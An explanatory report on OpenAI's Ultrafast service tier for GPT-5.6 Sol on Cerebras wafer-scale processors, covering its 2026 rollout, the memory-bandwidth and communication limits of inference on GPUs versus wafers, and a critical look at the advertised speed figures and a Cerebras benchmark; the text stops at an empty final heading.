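# OpenAI's Ultrafast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips

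## What OpenAI announced in August 2026

On 13 August 2026, OpenAI previewed Ultrafast, a class of service for businesses that want faster answers from its AI models. The preview ran GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model, on processors from the Californian chip maker Cerebras instead of the graphics processors (GPUs) that OpenAI uses for most of its computing. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), Ultrafast produces up to 750 output tokens per second and is up to 14 times as fast as the company's Standard service.

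A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. Output speed is the number of tokens per second that a model writes in one response after it starts writing. The figure of 750 therefore excludes the wait before the first word and does not measure how many users the machines can serve at once.

Together, the two figures imply a speed of roughly 54 tokens per second for Standard. At these speeds, a 3,000-token answer, or a few pages of text, would take about 56 seconds on Standard and four seconds on Ultrafast. However, OpenAI qualified both of its figures with "up to" and gave no typical speed.

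Ultrafast is a service tier, meaning a speed and price class for the same model. By mid-August OpenAI had three tiers for GPT-5.6 Sol: Standard, Fast and Ultrafast. They differ in inference, the running of a trained model to produce answers. Engineers can speed up inference without changing the model, and OpenAI had already been doing a good deal of that. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), which OpenAI published two weeks before the preview, lists both inference and the models themselves among the places where the company's engineers had found savings.

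### Who could use it

OpenAI first offered Ultrafast mode only to a small group of customers it had picked. They could use it through OpenAI's API (application programming interface), which lets a company's own software send requests to a model and receive answers. OpenAI promised wider access "as capacity grows" but gave no date. *Ultrafast mode preview*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, gave the same terms.

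Everyone else could fill in a form. On the sign-up page, *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, OpenAI said it would notify applicants when access expanded and choose customers by "workload fit and availability". It asked them to describe their workload, where delay hurts them, how much they expect to use, and their current provider. A firm whose workload suited the tier could presumably get access before one that had signed up earlier, even though Hall called this a waitlist in *OpenAI previews ‘Ultrafast’ GPT-5.6 Sol running up to 14 times faster*.

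OpenAI intended Ultrafast for live or nearly live work: voice calls, customer support, online shopping, financial research, responding to security incidents, and agents for software developers. An agent is a model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop until a task is done. It may write dozens of responses before a person sees anything, and the time it takes to write each one adds to the wait. OpenAI said its own engineers use Ultrafast during outages to read logs, work out a likely cause and prepare a fix.

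Some outside companies had been using the tier before the announcement, for coding, commerce, finance and support. John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street, one of those companies, called the increase in speed "impressive" and said it made working alongside the models more practical for developers. The customер remarks are decent evidence that firms were using the service, but weak evidence of how much they gained from it, because OpenAI chose which customers to quote.

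### GPT-5.6 Sol, then and now

OpenAI introduced the GPT-5.6 family on 26 June 2026, along with a new way of naming its models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the number gives the generation and the name gives the level of capability. Sol was the flagship, Terra was a cheaper model for everyday work, and Luna was the cheapest and least capable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the general release, describes Luna as the company's fastest model, which was true until OpenAI introduced a faster tier of Sol on different chips.

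"Most capable" meant the most capable of OpenAI's models. How Sol compared with competitors' models depended on the test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Sol scored 58.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad independent measure, a point behind Claude Fable 5 from the rival company Anthropic. Sol led Fable 5 by 80 to 77.2 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, but trailed it by 64.6% to 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks. A customer who bought Ultrafast in August was getting one of the two or three strongest models on the market.

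Ultrafast makes the model write each response faster. It is unrelated to GPT-5.6's "ultra" setting, which has several agents (four by default) work on parts of a task in parallel, so the task finishes sooner but uses more tokens. Another setting, "max", gives the model more time to reason before it answers, which makes it slower.

OpenAI runs automatic checks for misuse while Sol is writing. In higher-risk cases, chiefly in cybersecurity and biology, it may pause the response while a larger model reviews the conversation. OpenAI warned in June that these checks would delay some legitimate requests. Faster chips don't shorten the pauses, and incident response, one of the uses OpenAI recommends for the tier, is close to the kinds of cybersecurity work that are checked most strictly.

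GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's top model until GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, three weeks after the Ultrafast preview (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). On 22 September, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, placed the new Sol in the middle of the range, below Astra. OpenAI announced a further upgrade within days in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*.

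OpenAI launched the current models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, on 17 November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI) presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. OpenAI widened access to Ultrafast at the same time, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). Because "Sol" referred to OpenAI's best model in August but now refers to its second-best, any speed quoted for "Sol on Ultrafast" needs a generation number.

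### The path from February to August

Cerebras, based in Sunnyvale, California, makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, while other chipmakers cut a wafer into many chips. This leaves room for a large amount of very fast memory on the processor, which is the main source of the speed.

OpenAI and Cerebras announced their partnership on 14 January 2026. OpenAI planned to bring the hardware into its service in phases, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, an ultra-fast coding model powered by Cerebras*. The first phase came on 12 February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that produced more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras chips. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* noted that it was the first of OpenAI's GPT models to run on non-Nvidia hardware.

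Codex-Spark was a smaller model than GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's full-size coding model, and not just a faster version of it, as the name suggested (Willison, 2026, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark*). Willison, a software developer who had tried it before release, confirmed that it was much faster than OpenAI's other models. It handled only text, up to 128,000 tokens at a time. By default it made small, targeted edits and did not test its own code unless the user asked. In its own *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), OpenAI said it meant to put its larger frontier models on Cerebras hardware later, once the two firms had built up data-centre capacity.

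The model in the February release wrote so quickly that delays elsewhere became noticeable, so OpenAI reworked the connection between the user's machine and its servers. The company reported that this cut the overhead of each round trip by 80% and halved the wait for the first token. It intended the changes for all its models, so Sol's users stood to benefit on any tier.

In June, near the end of its preview of the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI wrote that the larger model, Sol, would start running on Cerebras hardware in July "at up to 750 tokens per second", with access limited at first to selected customers. OpenAI had therefore settled on the figure of 750 before the service opened, seven weeks before the August announcement. Buyers should read it as the speed the companies designed for until someone outside them measures it.

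GPT-5.6 was in restricted release at that point because the US government had asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of trusted partners. General release in ChatGPT, the API and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) followed on 9 July. The Cerebras version was working by then or very nearly, since *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Cerebras, 2026) dates one of the company's own tests of Sol on Ultrafast to 10 July.

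July ended without a public launch on Cerebras. On 30 July, customers got Fast mode, which OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduced as a replacement for an older offering called Priority Processing. Fast mode runs Sol at up to 2.5 times the Standard speed, "with no change in intelligence". The headline figure for Ultrafast, announced two weeks later, was up to 14 times. If both figures are relative to the same Standard speed, Ultrafast is up to 5.6 times as fast as Fast mode, which is still a large increase over what customers could already use.

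OpenAI had promised selected customers a July start but did not announce the service until August. Neither OpenAI nor Cerebras gave a reason for the delay. Both cited limited capacity, but only to explain the small number of customers. The delay may be shorter than it seems, because OpenAI wrote on 13 August that a group of companies had already been testing the service. It did not say when they began, and some may well have started in July.

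### What was new

OpenAI said in the announcement that before August, businesses that wanted answers in real time usually had to accept a weaker model. This was true of its own products. Codex-Spark was small and specialised, and Luna was fast because it was a less capable model.

How much a customer gave up by choosing the small model varied enormously with the work. The July results in OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 allow a comparison within the family:

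| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (long professional tasks) | 52.7% | 50.4% | 50.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 80 | 77.4 | 74.6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83% | 68.3% | 58.5% |
| GeneBench Pro (long analyses in genomics) | 28.7% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

Luna scores within three points of Sol on the professional tasks in the first row, so firms doing similar work had little reason to wait for Ultrafast. In genomics, Sol's score is more than two and a half times Luna's. Ultrafast mattered mainly to customers with work of this second kind, who need Sol's ability but can't tolerate its usual delay. There may not be many of them yet, because until August nobody could build a product on an OpenAI model that was both this capable and this fast.

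The new tier was slower than Codex-Spark, which had passed 1,000 tokens per second in February, a third more than Sol's maximum speed in August. OpenAI also limited Sol on Ultrafast to companies it had selected, whereas anyone who paid for ChatGPT Pro, a subscription for individuals, could try Codex-Spark from the first day, subject to queues when demand was high.

The advance was running such a large model at that speed. Cerebras says large models are slow because a GPU has to fetch the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, from memory outside the processor again and again as it generates text. The more weights there are, the longer each token takes.

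## How Cerebras chips make the model answer faster

That explanation holds for only one of the two phases of inference. In the first phase, prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that arithmetic speed limits prefill. In that phase, the processor fetches a block of weights once and applies it to every token of the prompt. In decode, it has to fetch the same block again for each new token.

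The circuits that do the arithmetic are therefore idle for most of decode. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia's research division, calculated that a machine writing only a few responses at a time uses 1% or less of its arithmetic capacity.

OpenAI's 750 tokens per second is a decode speed. A customer who submits a 500-page contract for a yes-or-no answer waits mostly for prefill, where Cerebras hardware has a much smaller advantage.

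### The ceiling on one response

A model can't write a token faster than the processor can read the data for it. For a single response this gives a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is how much data can move per second from memory to the circuits that compute. A GPU keeps the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is large and sits beside the processor chip. NVIDIA lists its current GPU, Rubin, with 288 GB of HBM and a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second. Llama 3 70B, an older open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights (also called parameters). At two bytes each, they take up 140 GB, so one Rubin GPU could generate at most about 137 tokens per second. Storing each weight in one byte would double that limit.

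The processor also has to read the KV cache, which stores results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at every step. For Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh give the cache's size as 1.3 GB for a 4,000-token conversation and 42.9 GB for a 128,000-token one. Reading the larger cache lowers the maximum speed from 137 to about 105 tokens per second.

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Only the bytes of the active weights count towards the ceiling, and these may be a twentieth of the total. The machine still has to hold all the weights, because the next token may need different experts.

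Actual speeds can fall well short of the ceiling. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports measurements of small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters writing one response at a time. Nvidia's L4, a modest GPU, reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, but the much faster H100 reached only 27%. The study attributes the H100's shortfall to the time the host computer takes to launch each small piece of work on the GPU. Larger models give the GPU more to do per launch, so they probably lose less speed to this delay. The result is still a reason to distrust any speed calculated from bandwidth alone.

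### Batching and drafting ahead

Operators process many responses together in a batch, because serving one at a time would leave most of an expensive machine's capacity unused. The processor fetches a block of weights once and uses it to compute the next token of every response in the batch. This raises the machine's total output but doesn't make any single response faster.

Up to a point, extra responses cost almost nothing because the arithmetic circuits were idle anyway. Beyond that point the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and every response slows down. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts the critical batch size at:

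bytes per weight × operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

For a Rubin GPU and one-byte weights, Nvidia's specifications give a critical batch size of about 450 responses. This estimate ignores the KV cache. Each response has its own cache, so in long conversations, adding a response to the batch also increases the amount of data the GPU must read from memory.

Mixture-of-experts models gain less from small batches because different responses need different experts. Suppose a model uses one expert in 20 for each token and the choices are independent. By Erdil's formula, a batch of 20 responses will need about 64% of the experts. The machine therefore reads nearly 13 times as much expert data as it would for one response, to produce 20 tokens instead of one.

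Speculative decoding speeds up a single response. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it processes a prompt. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. The maximum speed rises with the average number of tokens gained per pass. If the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80% chance of being accepted, the average is about 3.4.

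Speculative decoding helps less in a mixture-of-experts model. If the model uses one expert in 20 for each token, checking five positions could require reading 4.5 times as much expert data as generating one token. If only reading time mattered, that would be slower than generating the 3.4 tokens one at a time. However, neighbouring tokens often share experts, which reduces the reading, and a single pass incurs the fixed delays between chips once instead of three or four times. Cerebras does not mention speculative decoding in its accounts of the Sol service, so it is unclear whether the 750 tokens per second depends on it. If it does, the speed will vary with how predictable the text is.

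### Why adding GPUs stops helping

The obvious remedy for slow reading is to split each layer over more GPUs, so that each reads a smaller share of the weights at the same time. But the GPUs have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, and none can continue until the exchange is complete. In a simplified form of Erdil's model:

time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × time per exchange + bytes read ÷ (number of GPUs × bandwidth of each)

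Adding GPUs shortens the second part but lengthens the first, because an exchange among more GPUs takes longer. Every model therefore has a number of GPUs beyond which adding more makes it slower. Erdil calculated that on Nvidia H100s, Llama 3 70B peaks at 234 tokens per second with 26 GPUs, and GPT-4, based on an outside account of its design, peaks at 56 with 173 GPUs. Erdil concluded that communication delays constrain large-scale inference more than memory bandwidth does.

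Davies and colleagues are more hopeful about GPUs. They modelled 128 chips with memory like that of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which preceded Rubin, and found a maximum of 776 tokens per second for Llama 3 405B and 661 for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters. These speeds are close to OpenAI's figure for Sol. However, they were looking for physical limits, so they left out software overhead. They also assumed that an exchange among many chips takes 1.5 microseconds (millionths of a second). Erdil's figure, taken from the code of Nvidia's own communication library, is at least 6.8 microseconds, plus 10 more each time the number of servers doubles.

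So the main question is how fast those exchanges can be. Davies and colleagues found that delays much above a microsecond waste the benefit of faster memory.

### One wafer in place of many chips

The Cerebras design shortens the time spent both reading weights and exchanging data. Its processor, the Wafer-Scale Engine 3 (WSE-3), holds the weights in SRAM, on-chip memory that is much faster than HBM. According to Cerebras (2026), the WSE-3 has 44 GB of SRAM spread among 900,000 cores (small processing units), with a total bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second. Each core has roughly 49 kilobytes of memory right beside it, and the total bandwidth is about 1,100 times that of a Rubin GPU.

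Cerebras has the wafer patterned as a grid of 84 identical blocks and runs wiring across the strips where other chipmakers would cut. Every wafer contains flaws, so the company builds 970,000 cores, enables 900,000 of them, and routes the wiring around the defective ones (Xie, Nanos and Kan, *Cerebras*, SemiAnalysis, 2026). Half of the silicon is memory.

GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't fit on one wafer, so Cerebras splits the model between layers and spreads it over several CS-3 systems, each containing one WSE-3. Each wafer permanently stores the weights of its own layers. For each token, the first wafer runs its layers and passes the activations, or intermediate results, to the second, which does the same. The last wafer produces the token, and the cycle starts again for the next one. Engineers call this arrangement a pipeline.

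A model can be split across several wafers because the activations that pass between them are small. If a layer's output is 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, a wafer has to send 20 kilobytes. Its external links carry only about 150 GB per second, one-sixth of what a single Blackwell GPU can exchange with its neighbours, but they can send 20 kilobytes in around a tenth of a microsecond. The weights have to stay on their wafers because moving 44 GB of them over the same links would take 0.3 seconds, during which Sol is supposed to write 220 tokens.

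The frequent exchanges within a layer still take place, but between cores on the same wafer, and they still take time. In *WaferLLM* (2025), He, Huang and colleagues describe a system they built for running language models on an earlier Cerebras wafer, the WSE-2. Each core can exchange data directly only with its immediate neighbours. A message to a distant core may need a thousand hops, and reaching that core's memory can take up to 1,000 times as long as reaching local memory. Their system ran at least 100 times as fast on the wafer as software written for other kinds of chip.

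Measurements by He and colleagues show that only part of the WSE-2's bandwidth advantage translates into faster decoding. By their figures, the chip has about 7,000 times the memory bandwidth of a GPU. It was 606 times as fast as an Nvidia A100, a GPU of the same manufacturing generation, at multiplying a matrix of weights by a single token's activations, which is the central operation of decode. It was about 38 times as fast at decoding as a whole. They attribute the shortfall to immature software, hardware limits, and models designed for other machines. They ran the smaller models in full but only some layers of the larger ones, so their results for models of around 70 billion parameters are less certain. The paper lists no authors from Cerebras, which makes it some of the best evidence that the basic design works.

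### A hypothetical example

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) comes closest to giving it, counting Sol among "multi-trillion-parameter models". *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, SemiAnalysis, 2026) treats Sol as a mixture of experts.

The figures below are hypothetical. They are based on an outside guess that Sol has 3 trillion parameters in 70 layers, with 150 billion parameters active for each token and one byte per parameter. They also assume that Sol generates the full 750 tokens per second without speculative decoding.

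| Quantity | Result | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers needed to hold the weights | about 68 | 3,000 GB ÷ 44 GB |
| Time per token | 1.33 milliseconds | 1 second ÷ 750 |
| Time per layer | 19 microseconds | 1.33 milliseconds ÷ 70 |
| Weight reads for one response | 112 terabytes per second | 150 GB × 750 |

The bandwidth in the last row is nearly six times that of a Rubin GPU, so a single GPU couldn't supply it even if the model fitted on one. The weights alone would fill 11 Rubin GPUs. Those 11 have a combined bandwidth of 211 terabytes per second, enough in principle for 1,400 tokens per second, and a full rack of 72 has 1,400 terabytes per second. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, GPUs could match Ultrafast.

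Whether GPUs can stay within the 1.33 milliseconds available per token depends largely on how long the exchanges take. Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer, or 210 per token in this example. At their figure of 1.5 microseconds each, the exchanges take 0.32 milliseconds, about a quarter of the time available. At the 6.8 microseconds that Erdil took from Nvidia's library, they take 1.43 milliseconds, which exceeds the limit even without the time GPUs need to read the weights. Specialised software can be faster than the standard library, and OpenAI later offered an Ultrafast tier on Nvidia GPUs, though at less than half Sol's speed.

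In this example, each layer has about 2.1 GB of active weights, which a WSE-3 can read in a tenth of a microsecond at its peak bandwidth. The calculations take perhaps another 0.3 microseconds, based on Xie and colleagues' figure for the wafer's arithmetic speed. Reading the weights and doing the calculations therefore use only a small fraction of the 19 microseconds available. Passing the activations to the next wafer takes about five microseconds, nearly all of it network delay. Communication between cores, reading the KV cache, and other overheads would have to take up most of the remaining 14.

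These are peak rates, and actual rates will be lower. But the wafer has so much bandwidth that reading weights is probably no longer the main constraint. This fits the WaferLLM results and explains why a processor with 1,100 times a GPU's bandwidth makes the service only "up to 14 times" as fast.

These estimates depend on the guess. Four-bit weights, for example, would halve both the number of wafers and the amount of data read. Cerebras says it serves Sol at the same precision as OpenAI's standard service, but neither company has named that precision. VentureBeat reports that Cerebras runs Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion four-bit parameters, on about 20 CS-3 systems, although its weights alone would fit on 12. If Sol needed extra room in the same proportion, the 68 wafers in the example would become roughly 115.

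### What the design gives up

The most obvious drawback is capacity. A whole wafer holds 44 GB, less than a sixth of the memory attached to one Rubin GPU. Cerebras can't easily fix this by making the memory cells smaller, because chipmakers can barely shrink SRAM any further. The WSE-2 held 40 GB, so a full generation of manufacturing progress added only 4 GB.

The KV cache has to share that space with the weights. In the example, each layer takes about 43 GB, so splitting the model between layers puts one layer on each of 70 wafers and leaves around 1 GB per wafer, or about 80 GB in total, for everything else. That would be too little for two 128,000-token conversations if Sol's cache were as large as Llama 3 70B's. So the example can't be quite right. Sol may be smaller than guessed, its weights may take less than a byte each, or Cerebras may keep part of the model or the cache elsewhere.

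Newer models compress the cache heavily. Patel and Singh say DeepSeek's method cuts it to about a tenth of what the original design would need. But users keep sending longer prompts. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found a median input of 96,300 tokens, while Cerebras plans for an average of 64,000. Nearly half of the requests exceeded 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras's public service accepted as of May.

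Each CS-3 comes with a separate server that has 6 terabytes of ordinary memory for storing caches. But moving a cache back to the wafers takes time because it has to pass through the same low-bandwidth links.

In August Xie and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need at least around 20 wafers to run with a context window (the most text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. Serving 256 requests at once would take around 40. They expected OpenAI to save memory by limiting Sol on Cerebras to 256,000 tokens instead of its full million. Eight days later Cerebras wrote that Sol keeps the same "context configuration" as on OpenAI's standard service, which seems to contradict that expectation. A customer with very long inputs may want to ask for the limit in writing.

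Cerebras can't easily widen these narrow links because all 84 blocks on the wafer have to be identical for the wiring between them to line up. To add more connections at the edge, Cerebras would have to add them to every block, including those in the middle, where they would take up space and connect to nothing.

A pipeline also needs many responses in progress at once to keep its wafers busy. A response can't start its next token until the current one has passed through every wafer, so a 70-wafer machine serving one response would leave 69 wafers idle at any moment. To avoid this, Cerebras has to keep about 70 responses, or groups of responses, at different stages of the pipeline. At 750 tokens per second each, 70 responses together produce 52,500 tokens per second, which is good for the economics if there is enough demand. But each response in progress needs its own KV cache, so keeping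 more wafers busy takes more memory.

Spreading a model over more wafers doesn't speed up a single response, either. It makes room for a larger model and allows more responses in parallel, but each extra wafer adds a transfer to every token. In the 70-wafer example, the transfers take 350 microseconds, about a quarter of the time per token. Cerebras said at launch that its approach "scales smoothly with model size", which is a fair description of fitting larger models but less so of speed.

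These limits make the wafer a specialised machine. Davies and colleagues modelled a wafer-scale design of their own, with different specifications from Cerebras's, and found it very fast for individual users. But at the low speeds that most users accept, it was almost ten times less cost-effective than chips with HBM-type memory. Davies and colleagues work for Cerebras's main competitor, but their reasoning doesn't depend on that. HBM holds far more responses per dollar, and a customer who doesn't mind waiting doesn't need the wafer's speed.

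### What the newer CS-4 changes

Cerebras announced its next system, the CS-4, on 18 August 2026, five days after the Ultrafast preview. Each rack contains three WSE-3 Turbo wafers. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* questions whether the chip is really new, since it has the same number of transistors and cores, 44 GB of memory, and manufacturing process as the WSE-3.

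The difference is that it runs at twice the clock speed, thanks to better cooling and about twice the electrical power. This doubles the memory bandwidth, which ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives as 43 petabytes per second for each wafer. The external links also carry twice as much data. A transfer between wafers takes 3 microseconds through a network switch or 2 over a direct connection, down from 5 on the CS-3.

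If everything on the wafer takes half as long in the hypothetical example, the time per token falls from 1.33 milliseconds to between 0.63 and 0.70, depending on the type of link. The speed rises to between 1,400 and 1,600 tokens per second. So "twice as fast" is a reasonable expectation for a model like Sol, although it depends on the faster transfers as well as the doubled bandwidth. Xie and colleagues expected nearly 4,000 tokens per second on frontier models, but they also put the CS-3 at 2,000, well over twice what OpenAI quoted for Sol on that system.

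Cerebras (2026) also extrapolates from its own tests that the CS-4 can exceed 1,000 tokens per second on models of more than 10 trillion parameters. With one-byte weights, such a model would need about 227 wafers. Even at 2 microseconds each, transfers between wafers would take nearly half of the millisecond available for each token. The claim could be true, but the system would have little time to spare.

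The CS-4 doesn't solve the memory problem, so for now Cerebras pairs it with other chips, such as AMD's or Amazon's, which do the prefill and pass the results to the wafers for decode. Each kind of chip then does the work it suits best. But as Xie and colleagues point out, the buyer fixes the ratio of the two kinds of hardware when ordering, whereas an operator with only GPUs can reassign them as the work changes.

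The pairing may also explain why efficiency estimates differ. Cerebras advertises up to ten times the CS-3's output per watt, citing internal tests and projections. Xie and colleagues expect at most a slight improvement from the rack itself.

The CS-5 is due in 2027, with a new wafer and a target of up to 5,000 tokens per second for models the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. Memory per system won't increase until the CS-6, which has no announced date. For the CS-6, Cerebras plans to stack DRAM, the denser memory also used to make HBM, directly on the wafer, so that a large model needs far fewer systems.

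## Checking the speed figures

The 750 tokens per second that OpenAI quotes for Sol and the 5,000 that Cerebras is aiming for with the CS-5 are both output speeds. Output speed is one of three quantities that determine how fast a service feels, and announcements tend to fail to distinguish them.

### Three measures of speed

Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer. Output speed covers the writing after that. End-to-end time is the whole period from giving a job to having the result, including any tool calls. For a single response the three fit together simply:

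end-to-end time = time to first token + remaining tokens ÷ output speed

Models that reason before they answer complicate the first measure. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and the services that run them, therefore also records the time to the first *answer* token, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. Its comparison from the end of October, *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)*, lists 91.59 seconds for both of Sol's times, so no reasoning text seems to reach the customer while Sol works. Sol then took about five seconds to write a 500-token answer at 102 tokens per second. These figures are for Standard at the "max" reasoning setting.

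A higher output speed would shorten the wait of a minute and a half, which is mostly decode time because the model writes its reasoning token by token like any other text. Until November, Artificial Analysis estimated this wait from the average number of reasoning tokens and the output speed, so 91.59 seconds corresponds to roughly 9,200 hidden tokens. At a steady 750 tokens per second, Sol would generate them in a little over 12 seconds and finish the whole response in about 14.

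Faster decoding does not shorten the time a service spends receiving, queueing and reading the prompt. The research group Epoch AI measured this delay for Sol with reasoning switched off, sending 30 requests at six prompt lengths. Its fitted curve gives a wait of 1.2 seconds for a 50,000-token prompt, 4.1 seconds for 250,000 and 18 seconds for 850,000, and doubling the length of a long prompt more than doubles the reading time.

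Epoch AI didn't test Ultrafast, and neither OpenAI nor Cerebras has published a time to first token for it. If that time were the same as on the ordinary service, a 500-token answer to a 250,000-token prompt would take 13.4 seconds at 54 tokens per second and 4.8 seconds at 750. The full answer would arrive less than three times as fast, even though the output speed would be 14 times as high.

### What "up to" leaves open

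"Up to 750" is a maximum, so a service could meet it by reaching 750 on short prompts overnight, even if it ran at 400 during office hours. Long prompts and heavy traffic can both slow decoding. The kind of text may also affect speed if a service uses speculative decoding, which is why Artificial Analysis switched to more varied prompts in March. OpenAI didn't describe the prompts behind its maximum.

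The "up to 2.5 times" figure for Fast mode is a maximum, and OpenAI commits to much less. In *Fast mode for API Customers*, it promises enterprise customers only that Sol will exceed 80 tokens per second 99% of the time. OpenAI calculates this from the median request in each five-minute period, so almost half of the requests in any period could be slower than that without breaking the promise. The August announcement contains no such promise for Ultrafast.

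### The baseline behind "14 times"

OpenAI did not publish the Standard speed it used for comparison. Its claims imply a speed of 54 tokens per second, which would put Fast mode at up to 134.

Measured speeds for Standard are higher, at least from the autumn:

| Speed of GPT-5.6 Sol | Tokens per second | 750 is this many times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, implied by OpenAI's claims | 54 | 14 |
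| Standard, measured in late October | 102 | 7.4 |
| Standard, measured in late November | 104–122 | 6.1–7.2 |
| Fast, implied by OpenAI's claims | 134 | 5.6 |
| Fast, promised to enterprise customers | 80 | 9.4 |

The November range comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol* and covers the different reasoning settings. It isn't strictly comparable with the October figure. On 3 November, Artificial Analysis began dividing all output tokens by the full duration of the request, including the wait for the first token. It also began averaging over several types of test, instead of using a single type with 10,000-token prompts. Including the wait lowers the measured speed, so the decode speed in November was probably somewhat higher than the table shows.

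This doesn't show that OpenAI exaggerated in August, because Standard may have been slower then. *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* (Dubach, 2026), a blog post based on Artificial Analysis data, gives a wait of about 146 seconds for Sol on the max setting at the end of August. If Sol wrote as many reasoning tokens then as it did in October, its speed was closer to 65 tokens per second than to 102. On that estimate, Ultrafast was nominally 11 or 12 times as fast as Standard when it came out, so "up to 14 times" would be generous but not absurd.

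By the autumn, the same claim was off by about half. Standard had sped up, perhaps because customers were moving to newer models and leaving more capacity for the old one. A speed given as a multiple of Standard is therefore of little use without a date, and buyers are better off comparing tokens per second.

### No outside measurement of Ultrafast

Nobody outside OpenAI and Cerebras appears to have published a measurement of Sol's speed in Ultrafast mode. In late November, Artificial Analysis's *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed three providers of the model, OpenAI, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, and had no separate entry for Ultrafast.

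A preview limited to hand-picked customers was unlikely to qualify for Artificial Analysis's tests. Artificial Analysis requires providers to serve its tests on the same public configuration that any ordinary developer would get, and it checks this from separate, anonymous accounts. It may now be too late to check the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast, because OpenAI's later *Fast mode FAQ* lists only GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as models that customers can request in that mode.

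Any future measurement is likely to come out below the advertised figure, even if the advertised figure is right. Suppose a service waits 1.2 seconds and then writes 3,000 tokens at exactly 750 per second. Artificial Analysis's current definition of output speed counts the wait, so the measured speed would be 577 tokens per second, almost a quarter lower. The same wait would reduce a speed of 54 only to 53, because a slower service takes much longer to write the same tokens and the wait is a small part of the total time.

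### Cerebras's race against Claude Fable 5

The most striking of the tests Cerebras ran itself used Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions in fields from chemistry to literature. Cerebras describes them as typically answerable only by people with PhDs. Sol on Ultrafast finished all of them in 11 hours and 11 minutes on 10 July. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes on 13 to 15 July, about seven times as long. Those times average 16 seconds per question for Sol and 113 for Fable 5. Both models ran at the "xhigh" reasoning setting, one level below max.

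Fable 5 can't have run for 78 hours without a break on the dates given, because they cover only three calendar days, or 72 hours. Perhaps Cerebras ran several questions at once and added up the times, or the dates are approximate. Cerebras doesn't say how many questions ran in parallel or whether it repeated the test. It also calls the two models' accuracy comparable without giving a score for either.

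A larger problem is that this test changed the model, the hardware and the coding agent at once. Sol ran on Cerebras chips inside Codex, while Fable 5 ran on Anthropic's ordinary service inside Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. A model that reasons at less length finishes sooner on any hardware, and the two agents may give their models different instructions and tools. Differences other than hardware can have a large effect. OpenAI reported, without mentioning Cerebras chips, that Sol used less than half as many output tokens as Fable 5 on a set of coding tasks and took less than half the time.

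Fable 5 may not have answered all the questions itself. When its safety filters flag a request, it can pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in June that this happened on 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code records the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so testers have to check the log to find it. Cerebras does not mention any switches.

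### The same model on both services

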